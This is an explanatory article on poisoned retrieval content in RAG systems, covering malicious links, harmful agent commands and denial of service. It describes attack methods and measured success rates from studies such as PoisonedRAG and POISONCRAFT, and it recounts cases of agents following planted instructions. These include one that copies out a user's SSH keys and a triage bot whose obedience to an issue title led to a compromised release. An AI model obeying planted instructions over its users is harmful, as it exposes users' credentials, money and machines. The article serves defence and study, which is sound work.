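# Malicious links, harmful commands and denial of service as goals of poisoned retrieval content

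## What is poisoned retrieval content, and how does it reach a language model?

Poisoned retrieval content is text that someone plants or alters in a collection of documents so that an AI system will fetch it and then behave as that person wants. The systems at risk use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question before the model answers. Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT's web search and many company chatbots work this way. RAG is appealing because a document collection can change every day, while a model's own knowledge stops at the end of its training. But people other than the system's owner can often add or change documents in the collection, which makes the system vulnerable.

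Much of the early research on this weakness looked at attacks that produce wrong answers. A planted passage can also show a user a malicious link, lead an agent (a language-model system that can take actions, such as running code or sending email) to run a harmful command, or make a system refuse questions, stall or run up costs. All of these attacks reach the model through the content it retrieves.

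### One question, step by step

An employee might ask a company's AI assistant how to claim back a train fare. The assistant can fetch text from a collection of documents, called a corpus, made up of the staff wiki, several years of support tickets and some outside web pages. Before anyone asks a question, software splits these documents into passages and runs each passage through an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

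When the question arrives, the retriever, the component that ranks passages by relevance, turns it into a vector too and compares that vector with all the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever keeps the *k* highest-scoring passages (five, in much of the research). Software pastes them into the prompt, next to the question and the developer's standing instructions, and the model writes its answer from that. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, put the whole process in two lines:

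$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\big(\{\mathrm{sim}(E(q),E(D_i))\}\big), \qquad y = F(q, R(q,\mathcal{D}), P)$$

Here *q* is the question, $\mathcal{D}$ the corpus of documents $D_i$, *E* the embedding model, *P* the developer's prompt, *F* the language model and *y* the answer. Neither line has a term for who wrote a passage, so the system ranks a page that a stranger planted yesterday by the same criteria as the company's expenses policy.

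In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute many weaknesses of these applications to data and instructions reaching the model through one channel. They compare this to SQL injection, a flaw in which a database executes text that an outsider typed into a form.

Agents repeat this loop of searching and reading many times. *SoK* (2026), a review of agentic RAG, points out that each extra search is another chance to retrieve planted content. What the agent reads can change its plan and choice of tools as well as its final answer.

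### Who can write to the corpus

In the invented company, anyone who has opened a support ticket can add text to the corpus. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives tickets and product reviews as examples of legitimate channels that feed a corpus, alongside web pages that the attacker publishes. One planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and the attacker never has to use the chatbot.

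Attackers can plant poisoned content in code repositories and in public wikis, which are open to outside edits. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier, conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. It also mentions insiders, who can write to a private corpus. Email may be the easiest route, because the attacker picks the recipient and the message enters the archive without anyone's approval. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points to EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability that let a poisoned email extract sensitive data without direct interaction with the user.

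Write access of this kind is usually limited. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, assume an attacker who can add and edit one document but cannot change or remove anyone else's, and may not be able to see them. So the planted passage has to influence the model's answer even though most passages in the prompt are genuine.

Some attackers compromise the retriever itself. In TrojanRAG, one of the attacks that Tran and colleagues survey, the attacker trains a retriever to return the attacker's text when a question contains a chosen trigger. This requires access to the retriever's training, or a victim who installs the compromised model. Most research is about poisoning the corpus, which an attacker can do with a web page or a ticket. Of the 64 papers that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count as mainly about attacks in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented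 Generation*, 42 study poisoning the stored knowledge and only 5 study manipulating the query or the retriever. Most of the rest study extracting private documents. Many corpus-poisoning studies assume that the attacker can examine a copy of the retriever, since popular ones are public, but does not alter the deployed one.

### Two conditions, and a product

Zou and colleagues set out two conditions that a planted passage must meet to work. The retrieval condition is that the passage must be among the top *k* passages retrieved for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that it must then lead the model to produce the output the attacker wants. They focused on wrong answers, but the generation condition also applies to other goals if "output" includes tool calls, the structured requests a model generates to make software do something.

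Their comparison tests show that a passage rarely works when it meets only one condition. The tests used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with a corpus of 2,681,468 passages and five planted texts per question. When the texts matched the question but supported no particular answer, they always filled the top five results, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. When the texts were tuned to steer the model without regard to matching the question, they never reached the top five, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 2% of questions. These were presumably the model's own mistakes, since it received none of the planted texts.

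Because a passage can act only after retrieval, the chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{goal met} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, as long as "success" means success that the passage caused. That restriction matters for goals such as denial of service. If a system normally declines a tenth of its questions, those refusals would otherwise be counted as successful attacks.

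Suppose an attacker targets 200 questions to the company assistant. The retriever returns the poisoned passage for 120 of them, and in 30 of those 120 cases, or 25%, the assistant does what the attacker wanted. Researchers would call the 60% of questions that retrieved the passage the retrieval success rate, and the 15% (0.60 × 0.25) on which the whole attack worked the attack success rate. Researchers who skipped the search and pasted the passage straight into the prompt would have reported 25%.

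Chang and colleagues criticize earlier studies of planted instructions for mostly assuming or arranging that the poisoned text would be retrieved, for instance by having the user ask about the "latest email" when that email was the poisoned one. In their own tests with natural questions on 11 standard corpora, the retriever never returned ordinary malicious text, but it returned text tuned for retrieval nearly every time. The probability of retrieval can therefore be almost anywhere from zero to one, depending on the attacker's skill and effort, and a reported success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test included the search.

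The two probabilities also depend largely on different parts of the system. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations and found that the retriever, the dataset and the number of passages fetched had the most effect on whether poisoned text was retrieved. Fetching five passages instead of two raised the chance by about 9 percentage points, and using a graph-based retriever instead of keyword ranking lowered it by about 17 points. What happened after retrieval depended heavily on the language model and on how many of the databases were clean.

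*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured only retrieval. With five planted documents per question, a modern embedding-based retriever ranked at least one of them in its top ten for every question in two scientific collections. When the same documents also contained injected instructions, it did so for 100% of questions in one collection and 98.8% in the other. An attacker could therefore swap one payload for another without hurting retrieval much, at least with that retriever, though some older ranking methods were more sensitive to the added text.

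The two probabilities are partly linked, though, because both depend on how many passages the system fetches. Fetching more gives a poisoned passage more chances to be retrieved, but also surrounds it with more genuine text.

### Instructions and plain content

Some poisoned passages contain instructions addressed to the model. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the model follows instructions in fetched content as if they were legitimate, although its user never typed them. Other poisoned passages contain no instructions but make false or misleading statements, and the model goes wrong by relying on its sources, as its developers built it to do. Shafran and colleagues call the two kinds active and passive. In the invented company, a support ticket with a line ordering the assistant to change its reply would be active. A forged wiki page that gives the wrong address for expense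 claims would be passive, but it would still send the employee to the wrong place.

Zou and colleagues tested both kinds. On Natural Questions, texts containing instructions succeeded for 62% of questions, and texts containing only misleading content succeeded for 97%. Most of this gap probably came from retrieval, because the retriever returned the texts with instructions less often. They scored 0.73 and the content-only texts 0.96 on a measure where 1 means that the planted texts filled the top five results. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, the retriever returned both kinds almost every time, and the success rates were closer, at 93% and 99%.

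Content-only passages have a clearer advantage in stealth. A filter can look for commands where none belong, but a fluently written false statement looks like any other until someone checks it.

### From search spam to hijacked agents

People manipulated retrieval systems long before language models. Shafran and colleagues trace the practice back to search-engine optimisation attacks, which push pages up the rankings for searches to which they are not relevant. With RAG, a model uses the top results to write an answer, so the user may never see the pages themselves.

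Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection and suggested that attackers could use old search optimisation tricks to promote their pages. Their list of threats was already nearly complete, covering phishing and malware links, intrusion into connected systems, and attacks that make replies useless or models unusually slow. They demonstrated several of these on Bing Chat and on mock applications built on GPT-4. The demonstrations were individual examples, using content that they had prepared and mostly placed where the model would read it. These examples showed that planted text could steer a model, but gave little indication of how often a search would find it.

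A year later, PoisonedRAG measured both conditions and narrowed the goal. For each target question, the attacker picks a false answer (in the running example, that Tim Cook runs OpenAI) and tries to make the system give it. With five planted texts per question, the attack worked for 97 of 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Much later work kept the same goal, probably in part because short factual answers are easy to score automatically.

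The 97% figure is dated. *DenialRAG* (2026) reran a version with one planted document instead of five and got an average of 54.7% on four cheaper models and 42.8% on four frontier ones. Part of the drop must come from planting fewer documents, so better models don't explain all of it. *Architecture Matters* (2026) criticizes the original evaluation for testing only the plain retrieve-then-answer pipeline, which seems a little unfair, since Zou and colleagues also tried an agent and a Wikipedia chatbot.

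The goals widened again from mid-2024. Shafran and colleagues used a single document to stop a system answering a question. Phantom, an attack from a separate group, had several goals, including privacy violations and denial of service. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) then described in *UniC-RAG* one method that could deliver malicious websites, harmful commands and denial of service, and planted 100 texts to cover as many as 2,000 unrelated questions. These goals suit attacks on many questions better than misinformation does, because a false answer has to fit its question, while the same link or refusal works for any question.

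### Where the three goals fit

Security researchers commonly sort attacks by what the victim loses: integrity (the system does what it should), availability (people can use it when they need it), or confidentiality (private information stays private). Xu and colleagues apply this scheme to 135 studies. Vassilev and colleagues use nearly the same scheme, but they call confidentiality "privacy" and add a category for getting around a model's restrictions in order to misuse it. Both place PoisonedRAG under integrity.

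An attacker may try to get a malicious link into the reply to send the user to a site that steals passwords or installs malware. An attacker may also try to make an agent carry out harmful commands, such as running code or making a tool call of the attacker's choosing. NIST's taxonomy classifies both goals under integrity, and includes harmful commands in the hijacking of agents.

Denial of service belongs under availability and takes two main forms. In jamming, a poisoned passage makes the system decline a question it would otherwise answer. In a slowdown attack, the content makes the model use far more computation while still answering correctly. The NIST definition includes the phrase "timely and consistent access", so it covers both. Xu and colleagues define availability attacks as those that make a system refuse or fail to answer, which fits jamming well but slowdown attacks poorly.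 Tran and colleagues sort attacks by accuracy, privacy and fairness, with no separate category for denial of service.

The integrity label describes only the start of a harmful-command attack. In one test by Chang and colleagues, a poisoned email led an agent to run a script that copied out the user's SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other machines. The result was a loss of confidentiality, whereas a command that deleted files would cause a loss of availability.

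## How can a poisoned passage send a user to a malicious website?

For the attack to work, the system must retrieve the passage and the model must repeat the malicious link. The user must then click the link and type in a password, install a program or pay.

### From passage to harm

In the invented company, an attacker might open a support ticket that mentions an expenses website the attacker controls. When an employee asks how to claim back a train fare, the retriever returns the ticket along with the real expenses policy. The model summarises the policy correctly and adds the address from the ticket, which the chat window turns into a clickable link. The employee has had good answers from the assistant before, so she opens the page, which looks like the company's login screen, and enters her password.

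Web search assistants make this attack simpler because they usually show links to the pages they retrieved. An attacker who owns one of those pages can get its link shown to the user without influencing the text of the answer.

The site may steal passwords, install malware, or pose as a shop to take card payments. Scammers also plant phone numbers, which work similarly. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) describes people who search for a company's number, call the one in the AI answer, and reach a scammer who poses as a company representative and asks for payment details.

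The assistant's reputation probably helps the attacker. ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026), a press release from a security company, warns that users assume someone has already checked the links in an AI answer. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* adds that AI answers often leave out the cues people use to judge a search result, such as the snippet of text under it. Neither company measured how much more readily people click as a result. The chance of harm is a longer version of the earlier product:

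$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{link shown}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{shown}) \times P(\text{loss} \mid \text{click})$$

The laboratory studies and product tests below measure only the first factor, the attack success rate. Victims have reported losses, so the other two factors are above zero, but those reports are not enough to estimate their size.

Some agents open links themselves, which removes the click and also the user's chance to notice an odd address. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reported on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs by nine models. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, although Claude Opus never did. That figure depends on the agents' judgement and can't stand in for how often people would fall for the same offer. (Attackers also use links to carry private data out of a system, which is a separate goal.)

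### Narrow and broad topics: the Thales study

Clop and Teglia (2024), working at the technology company Thales, ran an early test of malicious links in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*. The attacker tried to make the model add a link to its answer, advertise a food delivery service with a coupon code, or ignore the question and return a fixed message. They tested three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B.

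In the first experiment, the researchers skipped the search and placed a document containing an instruction among nine genuine ones, testing each of the ten positions. Averaged over the three goals and three question sets, the best combination of wording and position for each model worked 91% of the time on Llama-3 and 27% on Vicuna. The success rate fell as the planted document moved down the list, so an attacker gains from ranking first as well as from reaching the top *k*.

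Clop and Teglia then tested whether the retriever would return planted passages on a chosen topic. In a collection of 3,633 medical documents, it ranked a planted passage in its top five results for 86% of questions about Alzheimer's disease but only 25% of questions about nutrition. In a general collection of more than 5 million documents, the figures were 61% and 25%. Clop and Teglia attribute the gap to the obvious keyword that the Alzheimer's questions share, whereas nutrition questions can be about almost any food, vitamin or diet.

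When both halves were used together and the system fetched five documents from the medical collection, Llama-3 and Mistral gave the attacker's link for 86% of the Alzheimer's questions. The passage was retrieved at the same rate, so these two models included the link practically every time they received the passage. Vicuna gave the link for 32% of questions, and for 46% when the system fetched only three documents, which is well above its supposed maximum of 27%. Clop and Teglia suspect that the link worked better here because the planted text presented it as being about Alzheimer's, which made it relevant to the question. If they are right, tests that use an unrelated link understate the risk.

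Another attack tampered with the retriever itself, in a scenario where the victim trains it on the attacker's data. The retriever then ranked the planted document first for at least 97% of questions on either topic, and its performance on ordinary questions showed no sign of a problem.

All three language models are now far out of date, so their compliance rates are mainly of historical interest. The gap between narrow and broad topics is more likely to still hold, because it comes from the retriever.

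### POISONCRAFT: any question, one website

*POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who cannot see users' questions or learn their topics. The attacker can add documents to the corpus but cannot read or change the existing ones. Whatever users ask, the attacker wants the model to answer truthfully and also refer them to the attacker's website, as a citation or a suggestion for further reading.

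The attacker does have a full copy of the retriever, and a sample of questions like the ones users will ask, which helps in tuning the passages beforehand. Shao and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\mathcal{P}} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{I}\big( w^* \in F(q, R(q, \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{P})) \big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{P}| \le n p$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of planted passages, $\mathcal{S}$ is the sample of questions and $w^*$ is the attacker's web address. The function $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the answer contains the address and 0 otherwise, so the sum divided by $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the share of sample questions whose answers contain it. The constraint limits the number of planted passages to a fraction *p* of the corpus size *n*.

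They set *p* at 0.5%, which comes to about 13,400 passages in the Natural Questions corpus and 26,200 in HotpotQA, whereas Zou and colleagues planted five per target question. A criminal could publish that many web pages, but adding that many passages to a company wiki without anyone noticing would be much harder.

The tests used two open retrievers, Contriever and SimCSE, and two language models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

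| Corpus and retriever | Passages fetched | Poisoned passage retrieved | Link in GPT-4o-mini's answer | Link in DeepSeek-R1's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Contriever | 5 | 37.7% | 31.9% | 37.6% |
| Natural Questions, Contriever | 20 | 56.9% | 31.1% | 56.0% |
| Natural Questions, SimCSE | 5 | 17.2% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 5 | 97.6% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| HotpotQA, SimCSE | 5 | 70.6% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

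Retrieval accounts for most of the variation. Shao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two corpora to the questions, which are much more diverse in Natural Questions and so harder to anticipate. The attacker also used a fifth of the test-set questions for tuning, with the rest kept for scoring, and so had a very good idea of what users would ask. This probably inflates the HotpotQA results most.

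By these figures, when GPT-4o-mini received a poisoned passage on Natural Questions with Contriever, it repeated the link 85% of the time with five retrieved passages and 55% with twenty. DeepSeek-R1's rate hardly fell as passages were added and was still 98% with twenty. The attack succeeded about equally often with several invented addresses, including one that differed from Google's by a single letter.

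Shao and colleagues also adapted PoisonedRAG to the same task. When the attacker did not know the exact question in advance, the attack succeeded for only 0.9% of Natural Questions queries on GPT-4o-mini with Contriever and five passages.

POISONCRAFT describes its attack as still effective against retrievers that the attacker has not seen, but its results support this only weakly. With as many as 50 passages fetched, text tuned for Contriever appeared in the results for 69% of questions on Contriever, 5% on SimCSE and 3% to 5% on three OpenAI embedding models. Text tuned for SimCSE reached 21% on Contriever but at most 6% on the OpenAI models. These are retrieval rates, so the share of answers containing the link could only be lower. An attacker who has to guess which retriever a company uses would mostly fail with this method.

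### Why accuracy checks miss the link

In an example from Shao and colleagues, the user asks who played Tibbs in the television series *In the Heat of the Night*. Both models correctly name Howard Rollins and then send the user to the attacker's site for more information. A test that compares the response with a reference answer would mark it as correct. A stricter test that checks whether the retrieved passages support the response would probably pass it too, because the site's address appears in one of those passages.

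User feedback is unlikely to help much in detecting the attack, since a user who gets a correct answer along with a malicious link has no obvious reason to complain. The correct answer may even make the link more convincing. Someone can eventually look up a planted false fact, but here the only sign of the attack is an extra web address, so detecting it requires checking that address.

The claim that answers stay accurate rests mostly on this one example. Shao and colleagues measured retrieval and whether the link appeared, but not whether the rest of the answer was right.

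In the example, DeepSeek-R1 produced visible reasoning before its answer, and in that reasoning it mentioned the planted instruction and treated it as a helpful suggestion. Shao and colleagues see this as a deeper vulnerability than GPT-4o-mini's, which is fair given the success rates. But the visible reasoning might also help a defender, because monitoring software could have found the mention of the planted instruction there. GPT-4o-mini's answer came with no such record.

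### Cases from 2025 and 2026

News reports about chatbots and scam sites often confuse two failures. A model that answers from memory can produce a wrong address that nobody planted, while a search assistant can retrieve a real page that a criminal published. Only the retrieved page counts as poisoned content, and even then it is often unclear whether the criminal was targeting AI systems or search engines in general.

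The best-known figure for how often models give wrong login addresses is 34%, and it reflects model error rather than an attack. In 2025 Netcraft, a company that detects and takes down phishing sites, asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The models gave 97 domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. Somebody could register the unused domains and wait for visitors.

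In the same article, Netcraft describes a case that did involve an attacker's page. Someone asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the Wells Fargo login address. The first result, ranked above the bank's own site, was a live imitation of it on Google Sites, Google's free web hosting service. Netcraft attributes this to the AI and says search optimisation was not involved, so the cause seems to be an ordinary phishing page and poor ranking.

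Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June 2026 with ordinary questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers. About 1.7% of the 2,905 answers (roughly 50) contained a malicious link, and 0.28% of the 20,706 links were malicious. Perplexity returned the most malicious links. In one case, the first link in a Copilot answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page on a lookalike domain. In another, an assistant recommended a fake shop when asked about the official Kohl's website.

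Netcraft says these were live sites under attackers' control, and that the assistants found them on the web rather than inventing them. The earlier test counted every domain that the brand did not own, while the later one counted only malicious links, so the fall from 34% to 1.7% doesn't show a twentyfold improvement. Netcraft also takes the results as a sign that criminals are optimising pages for AI search. That may well be true, but ordinary phishing pages that happened to rank well could have produced the same counts.

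Fake shops seem to be more common. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study of about 151 brands by the company Podqi. The study covered 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Podqi counted sellers of knockoffs as risky, as well as sites that impersonate retailers, so these rates are not comparable with Netcraft's. The sites came from the web, but the reported results don't establish that anyone planted them for chatbots to find. In June, TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) carried a similar warning about ChatGPT from the scam-checking service Ask Silver.

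AI recommendations have also led users to malware. Microsoft found criminals running imitation download sites for popular PC utilities such as HWMonitor, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites*. AI tools recommended the sites, and people who followed the advice installed software that gave the attackers remote access to their computers. The attackers sometimes used the computers to mine cryptocurrency. TechRadar does not explain how the criminals got the AI tools to mention the sites.

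The clearest evidence of deliberate planting concerns telephone numbers. In August 2025 several people reported scam numbers in Google's AI Overviews. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a man who wanted to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise, and a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service with no telephone support, who reached a supposed agent asking for screen access and money. Model error is a poor explanation, because an invented number would be very unlikely to connect to a scammer pretending to work for the right company. Morris's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers* recounts a WIRED report that scammers had slipped their numbers into web pages that feed the summaries. The OECD incident database entry *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) records financial losses and unauthorised charges.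 A second OECD entry, *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), reports that scammers had also exploited OpenAI's systems.

By September 2026, three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, had detected active campaigns of this kind against 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Thousands of new posts appeared every day on government and university websites and on social media. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reports that the campaign planted email addresses and links as well as phone numbers. Callers reached a professional-sounding call centre that offered to do what they wanted, such as cancelling a flight, at far above the official price, and some may never realise that they rang the wrong company.

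The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its vulnerability reward programme. OpenAI closed the report because the results were not reproducible, since a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Nearly every attack on a language model has this problem, and testers usually handle it as Netcraft and Podqi did, by asking many questions and reporting a rate.

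In another case, which involved no link for users to click, Netcraft found a criminal promoting a fake programming interface for the Solana cryptocurrency network through tutorials, forum posts and dozens of code repositories. Software that used the interface sent payments to the criminal's wallet. At least five developers had copied the malicious code into public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tool use. The criminal planted the material deliberately, but the evidence that an AI assistant passed the code on is circumstantial.

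### Controls that look at the link

Shao and colleagues tested three general defences against POISONCRAFT, none of which checks links. With Contriever on Natural Questions, rewording the user's question before the search raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 31.9% to 33.2%. Deleting exact duplicates from the corpus had no effect because the planted passages all differed. Re-ranking the results with a second model and keeping the top three lowered the rate to 25.1%. On HotpotQA, the same re-ranking lowered the rate only from 96.4% to 94.4%.

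A more direct control is for the assistant to check each address against a list of known malicious sites before showing it. This would have stopped at least some of the cases above. ESET New Zealand says that ChatGPT's search results were sending people to sites already classified as unsafe, including fake login pages and cryptocurrency scams. ESET, which sells security software, does not say how often this happened, but an assistant could in principle have checked those classifications too.

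Reputation depends on history, however, and a newly registered domain has none. A criminal can put up a fake bank page and collect passwords before anyone reports it. A rule that distrusts young domains would catch some of these pages, but it would also hide legitimate new businesses.

Neither approach works well for pages on old, respected domains. The fake Wells Fargo page that Perplexity recommended was on a Google domain, which no list will block. Netcraft also found more than 17,000 phishing pages on GitBook, a service that companies use for product documentation, and the phone-number campaign used government and university sites. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes attackers who put their lures on the shareable pages of AI platforms. A hacked legitimate site also keeps its good record until someone notices the break-in. A checker can judge the individual page instead of the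 domain, but the page can be as new as a freshly registered domain.

Globes reports that AI systems kept getting the scam phone numbers from archived copies of the planted posts after websites had deleted the originals. A link checker would also miss these numbers, because a phone number has no domain to look up.

An allowlist permits only approved addresses. This would work well for the invented company, because its expenses assistant needs to link to perhaps a dozen sites, and the attacker's portal would not be among them. The list should name specific sites or pages, since approving a whole hosting service would also approve pages made by anyone with an account there. A general search assistant can't restrict itself to a dozen sites, but it could keep a register of official login pages for well-known brands. This is roughly what a security executive quoted by SC Media meant when he called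 for guardrails that enforce correct addresses. But small brands, which are the least likely to be in such a register, seem to suffer most. Netcraft found more errors for regional banks and credit unions than for global companies, and Podqi found that scam sites most often displaced smaller brands.

Developers can also have the software attach links to the retrieved sources, so that the model cannot write its own. This would remove invented addresses like those from GPT-4.1. A planted link like POISONCRAFT's would still get through if the software accepts any address in the retrieved text. Accepting only the address of the retrieved document would block it, because the user would see a link to the wiki page or support ticket that contained the planted text instead of the attacker's site. Neither rule helps when the attacker owns the retrieved page, as in Netcraft's 2026 cases, because an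 accurate citation then links to the phishing site.

Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines blocked 99.78% of traditional search-spam attacks, while methods designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. The doubled rate may still be small, but with enough users even a small rate produces many bad links.

Assistants rarely warn users about risky shops. In Podqi's study, 57% of the answers that showed a risky shop recommended it, 34% showed it without comment, and only 9% warned the user. ChatGPT did best, with warnings in 24% of such answers, so an assistant can sometimes recognise a doubtful shop and still display it. Leaving the shop out would seem safer, partly because warnings rely on people paying attention. Some banks used to show each customer a personal image at login as proof that the site was genuine, but Netcraft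 says they have mostly given this up because customers often didn't notice when the image was missing. Netcraft suggests that brands tell customers to save the correct login address, but customers can lose the bookmark, as an imagined user had in one of the standard questions in Netcraft's 2025 test.

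## When does a poisoned passage lead to a harmful command being run?

A malicious link does nothing until somebody clicks it, but an agent can run a harmful command itself. The agent's language model only produces text, and separate software, often called the harness, finds the tool calls in that text and carries them out. A poisoned passage can therefore fail at several points after retrieval, and published success rates differ partly because researchers measure at different points.

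### Four events between the passage and the damage

Suppose the invented company turns its expenses assistant into an agent that can run scripts on a company server, perhaps to add up a spreadsheet of claims. An attacker opens a support ticket asking for a harmful script to be run, and the agent retrieves the ticket when an employee asks a question. Four more events must then follow for the attack to succeed.

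| Event | What must hold | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the harmful command | The model follows the planted text or relies on it as a source | The model ignores the text or warns the user |
| The model issues the command as a tool call | The developer has given the model a tool that can run it | With no such tool, the command stays in the answer as words |
| The software permits the call | The harness runs calls automatically, or a check or a person approves this one | A rule or a person rejects the call |
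| The command takes effect | The agent's account has the necessary rights, and the files or connections the command needs are there | A missing permission, a blocked connection or an ordinary error |

The chance of harm after retrieval is the product of the four:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{retrieved}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{issued} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{permitted} \mid \text{issued}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{permitted})$$

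A model might write a harmful command in 40% of cases and issue it as a call in 90% of those. If the harness permits half of the calls and half of the permitted calls take effect, the command takes effect in 9% of cases. Researchers who read only the model's output would report 40%.

A command can look harmless and still run an attacker's code, as when an agent runs a project's tests and one of the test files contains that code. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted this kind of code in 20 real software projects and let coding agents work on them. When the task was to run the tests, the agent read the planted file in 72.3% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those, or about 37% of all runs. The overall success rate was 44.7%, so in roughly one in six successful attacks the agent ran the code without reading it, and being more suspicious of what it read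 would not have helped.

The damage depends on what the agent's account can reach. A script that can only spoil the expenses spreadsheet when run under an account limited to that file could wipe the server under an administrator's account. Coding agents tend to be among the more dangerous cases because, as Bagmar and Saraf (2026) point out in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, the agent's process inherits the developer's whole working environment, including cloud credentials and keys for other services.

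In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an altered version of Cline, a coding agent. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the release stayed up for about eight hours and also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a blog's report that the attacker had obtained the token by planting an instruction in the title of a bug report, and that an AI bot that sorted bug reports followed it. If that is right, one line of planted text led to about 4,000 downloads of the altered release. OpenClaw is fairly harmless, but the attacker could have shipped something much worse the same way.

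### One poisoned email

Chang and colleagues tested the whole attack, from an ordinary question to running a script that copied out the user's SSH keys. Their corpus was the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose email archive is public. They used a language model to generate ten questions this employee might ask about the mailbox, and planted one email for each question. The agent had four tools, for searching and sending email, listing contacts and running Python code. In a second version, several agents split the work, with one coordinating, one retrieving, and others handling files, writing code and running it.

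Another condition, called "ideal", skipped the search and showed the agent the instructions directly, as many earlier studies had done. The ranges below cover three versions of the planted email.

| Harmful action | System | Search skipped | Search included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the script and send out the keys | GPT-4o, one agent | 2% | 2–4% |
| Run the script and send out the keys | GPT-4o-mini, one agent | 4% | 18–26% |
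| Run the script and send out the keys | GPT-4o, several agents | 58% | 56–80% |
| Run the script and send out the keys | GPT-4o-mini, several agents | 54% | 36–56% |
| Email a phishing link to all contacts | GPT-4o, one agent | 100% | 92–99% |
| Email a phishing link to all contacts | GPT-4o-mini, one agent | 44% | 58–84% |

Each figure comes from about 50 runs (ten questions, repeated five times), so 2% is one run and 80% is about 40. The difference between 2% and 4% is a single run, which is too small to be meaningful.

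The retriever returned the planted email in every script test, even when the agent had reworded the user's question before searching, so all the variation in those rows arose after retrieval. For GPT-4o-mini working alone, including the search raised the success rate from 4% to as much as 26%, although adding a search step should only lower the rate or leave it unchanged. Chang and colleagues suggest that text which closely matches the question is also more likely to influence what the agent does. Clop and Teglia suspected the same of links that seemed relevant to the topic.

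GPT-4o looks cautious in the first row and reckless in the fifth, although both attacks used the same kind of planted email. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the request looked. The model was cautious with an openly suspicious script but readily completed routine email tasks, such as writing to a user's contacts. A model's refusal rate for one harmful action is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour with another.

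The proposed explanation for the study's jump from at most 4% to 80% is that each agent in a team sees only part of the job. The agent that ran the code had seen only some Python from another agent, not the poisoned email or the user's question. This is plausible, but the researchers also rewrote the planted instructions for the team version, so some of the increase may come from the new wording. GPT-4o-mini's rates also rose, but by less. Chang and colleagues attribute its lower score to unsteady instruction-following, so the weaker model was safer here partly because it was less capable.

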